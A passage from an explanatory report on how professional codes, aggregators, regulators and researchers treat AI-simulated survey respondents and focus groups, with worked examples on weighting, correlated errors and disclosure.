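| Calling the result a poll or survey | Not for AI-created data | No specific rule | Reports should separate human from synthetic findings |
| Checking against people | Report whether and how it happened | Report the extent of human oversight | Needed before treating the data as equivalent to human answers |

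Courtright also discusses consent from the people whose data go into a simulation. Someone who answered a survey about shampoo may not expect the company to build a digital twin from those answers and question it about other products. Courtright advises researchers to explain such uses when they ask for consent and, if the original consent did not cover them, to consider carefully whether to use the data at all.

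The UK's Market Research Society (MRS) applies its *Code of Conduct 2023* to everything its members and accredited companies do professionally, so the code's general duties cover simulations. MRS's *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) separates members' obligations under the code from recommended practices, which it marks with the word "should". A buyer told that a supplier "follows MRS guidance" may want to ask which of these the supplier means. A later MRS paper, *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025), warns that synthetic data derive from historical patterns and struggle to reflect sudden changes, such as the change in travel after COVID-19.

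### Why a polling average leaves simulations out

Poll aggregators, which combine many polls into one estimate, can refuse synthetic results. FiftyPlusOne did so in March 2026, after the Heartland Forward simulation appeared in Axios. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) argues that a poll has to involve asking people, and that simulated results would damage the polling average.

Part of the problem is weighting. Aggregators usually give larger polls more weight, since more respondents mean less sampling error. Suppose one poll of 1,000 people finds 45% support and a simulation with 10,000 agents gives 52%. Weighting by size produces

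(1,000 × 45% + 10,000 × 52%) / 11,000 = 51.4%

so the simulation almost completely determines the result, although its extra agents contain no new information about the public. FiftyPlusOne points out that its models would have no way of knowing how much information a synthetic result does contain.

The other part is that simulations tend to be wrong together. If *k* estimates each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

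σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) / *k*]

If ten estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation (σ) of 4 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the correlation between the errors (ρ) is 0.8, that figure is 3.6 points, so averaging ten estimates is hardly better than using one. Simulations' errors may well be this correlated, because simulations draw on much the same text, demographic assumptions and earlier polls. FiftyPlusOne cites a February 2026 study, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, in which every model tested overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris.

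Real polls also share errors, as Verasight's Senate test showed, but each new poll adds interviews. FiftyPlusOne also fears a feedback loop, in which simulations learn from polls that themselves contain simulated answers. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) reports a related worry from Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University. She thinks political leaders may take their idea of public opinion from AI and reflect it back to the public, whose sense of reality would then rest on something artificial.

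The policy also excludes hybrid polls, so it rules out the Public Sentiment Institute's real interviews along with its AI agents' answers. An aggregator could instead accept the human results if the pollster published them separately.

### Principles for policymakers

None of these codes covers officials who ask a model about research findings or when two teams last played. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) propose five principles for such officials: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The three work at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, and their principles have no legal force.

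Rigour is the principle that matters most for conflation. Officials should treat a model's output as unverified until somebody has checked it against the original sources and human experts have tested it. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness means asking at every stage whom the model has left out or misrepresented, and looking elsewhere for information about them. Control includes keeping the ability to do the work without the model.

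Fourie and colleagues argue that using a model without disclosing it isn't plagiarism, because no other author's work has been taken. They think its use should be disclosed because people can accept a policy as legitimate only if they can understand how officials arrived at it. How much explanation is needed depends on what the model did, with little needed for correcting grammar and more for contributing to the substance. In their own statement, for example, they disclose that a model helped to collect and synthesise sources and wrote the first draft of a table, and that they verified all factual claims.

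The principles work better for facts than for simulated opinions. An official can check a quotation against a court judgment, but there is no source for checking a simulated 58%. If the principle of rigour were applied strictly, that figure would remain unverified until the city asked some residents. Fourie and colleagues do not discuss this case.

### When may a party use a simulated focus group?

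Political parties often hold focus groups, in which six to ten people discuss a topic, to learn why voters think as they do. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) set out when a simulated group might be acceptable, depending on the group's purpose, the harm a wrong result could do, and how closely the simulation is tied to data from real voters.

| Purpose | Internal exploration | Limited, reversible decision | High-stakes decision |
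|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how voters form and justify their views | Human group | Human group | Human group |
| Comparing prepared messages or scenarios | Invented personas, or personas based on voter data | Personas based on voter data, with a human check added | Simulation checked against people, then live groups or experiments before launch |

The top row never changes, because the party wants to observe people influencing each other. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. To find out what worries residents about the $9 charge, the city needs to hear from them. A simulation is reasonable if the city has already written 12 versions of a leaflet and wants to discard the weakest.

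Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary campaign that has three messages. The simulation ranks message A first and B second. In live groups, voters respond most strongly to B and doubt A's credibility, for reasons the simulation did not predict. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on its cost, rewrites it and tests it again with a live group. Because the example is invented, it is not evidence that the procedure works. The example is also stricter than the table, because the party uses live groups at the middle level of risk, where the general rule would accept a simulation with a human check.

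The third criterion does not measure accuracy. The interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues would score well on it, but they did not help predict people's choices in games played for money. A party would still need to test the simulation on the kind of question it wants answered.

The paper addresses selection, which the disclosure lists omit. It warns of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. As safeguards, it suggests separating the team that orders a simulation from the team that interprets it, letting an internal critic demand another simulation or a human group, and bringing in outside auditors when the stakes are high. It also rules out some uses, such as refining messages meant to stop people from voting, no matter how accurate the simulations are.

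Party staff may also forget how to interpret real groups if simulations always come first. Novelli and colleagues concede that a party that never did research with real groups has less to lose, and might gain.

### Evidence in proportion to the decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers AI models in general, and proposes seven steps:

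1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a model decides which patients can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Influence and consequences are both high, so the company needs strong evidence. If the evidence falls short, the company can add other data so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, change it, or stop using it.

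FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, but companies have a good reason to follow it because the agency that wrote it also judges their applications.

These steps assess whether a model is credible for a particular use, which makes them useful well beyond medicine. The city could accept a silicon sample for choosing between leaflets and reject the same sample as its only evidence of public support. The US Department of Veterans Affairs would have needed a plan for establishing the credibility of the program that flagged contracts as "munchable" before anyone relied on it. The department could have tested the program on contracts that hospital staff had already judged. A test that included ceiling lifts for moving patients might well have exposed the problem.

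*Beware of Botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024) offers managers a simpler scheme, which sorts chatbot uses by how much accuracy matters and how hard an answer is to verify. Brainstormed ideas are hard to verify, but little depends on any single one. When an answer is both important and hard to verify, users have to check it meticulously. Simulated opinions are always hard to verify, so their place in the scheme depends on how important they are. That can change, for example if a percentage produced to stimulate discussion is later used in a board paper.

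Newer guidance is more specific to simulated customers. ESOMAR issued advice in 2025 for buyers evaluating synthetic-data products, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) mentions. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), part of a research programme run jointly with the simulation company Artificial Societies, proposes that every synthetic study document how it built its personas, what level of validity it aims for and what it claims about subgroups. Documenting the level of validity would force a vendor to say whether it predicts survey answers or actual behaviour. The paper stresses that agreement with surveys cannot establish that a simulation predicts what people will do, which is usually what a company wants to know.

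Some suppliers give similar advice. In Research Live's *Terms of engagement*, Hasdeep Sethi, who leads AI work at the research group Strat7, says synthetic data should complement research with people, not replace it, especially where a wrong decision would be expensive.

### Three cases under the rules

Heartland Forward published its simulation before AAPOR amended its code. The new wording would have barred AAPOR members from calling the document a "Maternal Health Poll" or its agents "respondents", and required them to report that no humans had answered. The claim that Aaru's data were "exceptionally accurate", made without supporting figures, would also have been hard to reconcile with the code's ban on implying more confidence than the data warrant.

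The ICC/ESOMAR code might have permitted the document, since the box at the end disclosed the simulation. Neither code covers Axios, but an AAPOR member would have had to ask Axios for a correction without waiting for critics to notice the omission. All of this assumes that somebody involved had agreed to follow one of the codes.

The invented West Ham match would have failed the test of rigour if anyone had checked a list of fixtures. But West Midlands Police might never have applied the test, since its chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI. An organisation that doesn't know its staff use a model will not follow rules written for models. A general rule that someone must open the source before a claim enters a report would have worked whether the match came from Copilot, Google or an officer's memory.

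The false references in Deloitte's report show a gap in the disclosure rules. AAPOR's task force does not generally require researchers to disclose AI that helps write a report, because readers can inspect the report. Fourie and colleagues ask for little disclosure when a model only improves the language. Using AI to complete citations according to a style guide seems like that sort of task, yet it put nonexistent books into Deloitte's report. Looking up each reference would have caught them, but disclosure alone probably would not have.

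### Lost labels and discouraged experiments

One objection to all disclosure rules is that people drop the label when they quote a figure. If each writer who repeats a simulated percentage has an 80% chance of keeping its label, the chance that the label survives three repetitions is about 51% (0.8³). The codes can do little to prevent this, because most people who repeat a figure are not researchers.

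Wording can slow the loss of information about where a figure came from. Without the methods box, readers can still tell that "Aaru's model predicts that 52.6% of Americans would say they trust their doctors" reports a model's prediction, but they can't tell that from "52.6% of Americans trust their doctors". A journalist would have to rewrite the first sentence to remove the information. This is the best argument for AAPOR's restriction on the words "poll" and "survey", which can otherwise seem pedantic. The experiments on AI labels suggest that even labels that survive may have modest effects, because they did more to make readers check sources than to change what readers concluded.

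The codes as written prohibit very little, despite the opposite complaint that strict rules will discourage useful exploration. AAPOR's members may simulate whatever they like if they describe it accurately, and the task force expects a few sentences of description to be enough. It is less clear whether researchers must disclose synthetic respondents used only to test a questionnaire. The required disclosures cover AI used as a respondent, but the task force compares this kind of testing to a colleague's help, which needs no disclosure. A cautious researcher might avoid a harmless test because of this uncertainty, which a clear exemption would remove.

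The complaint applies more strongly to FiftyPlusOne's ban on hybrids. AAPOR's wording would apparently allow a pollster to call the result of a mixed-subjects design a survey, since people remain the primary source. FiftyPlusOne's policy seems to exclude these designs along with samples padded with agents, although they don't have the padded samples' bias. Little is lost for now, because the measured gains in precision have been modest. An aggregator that accepted mixed-subjects designs would also have to examine each pollster's method to distinguish them from padded samples.
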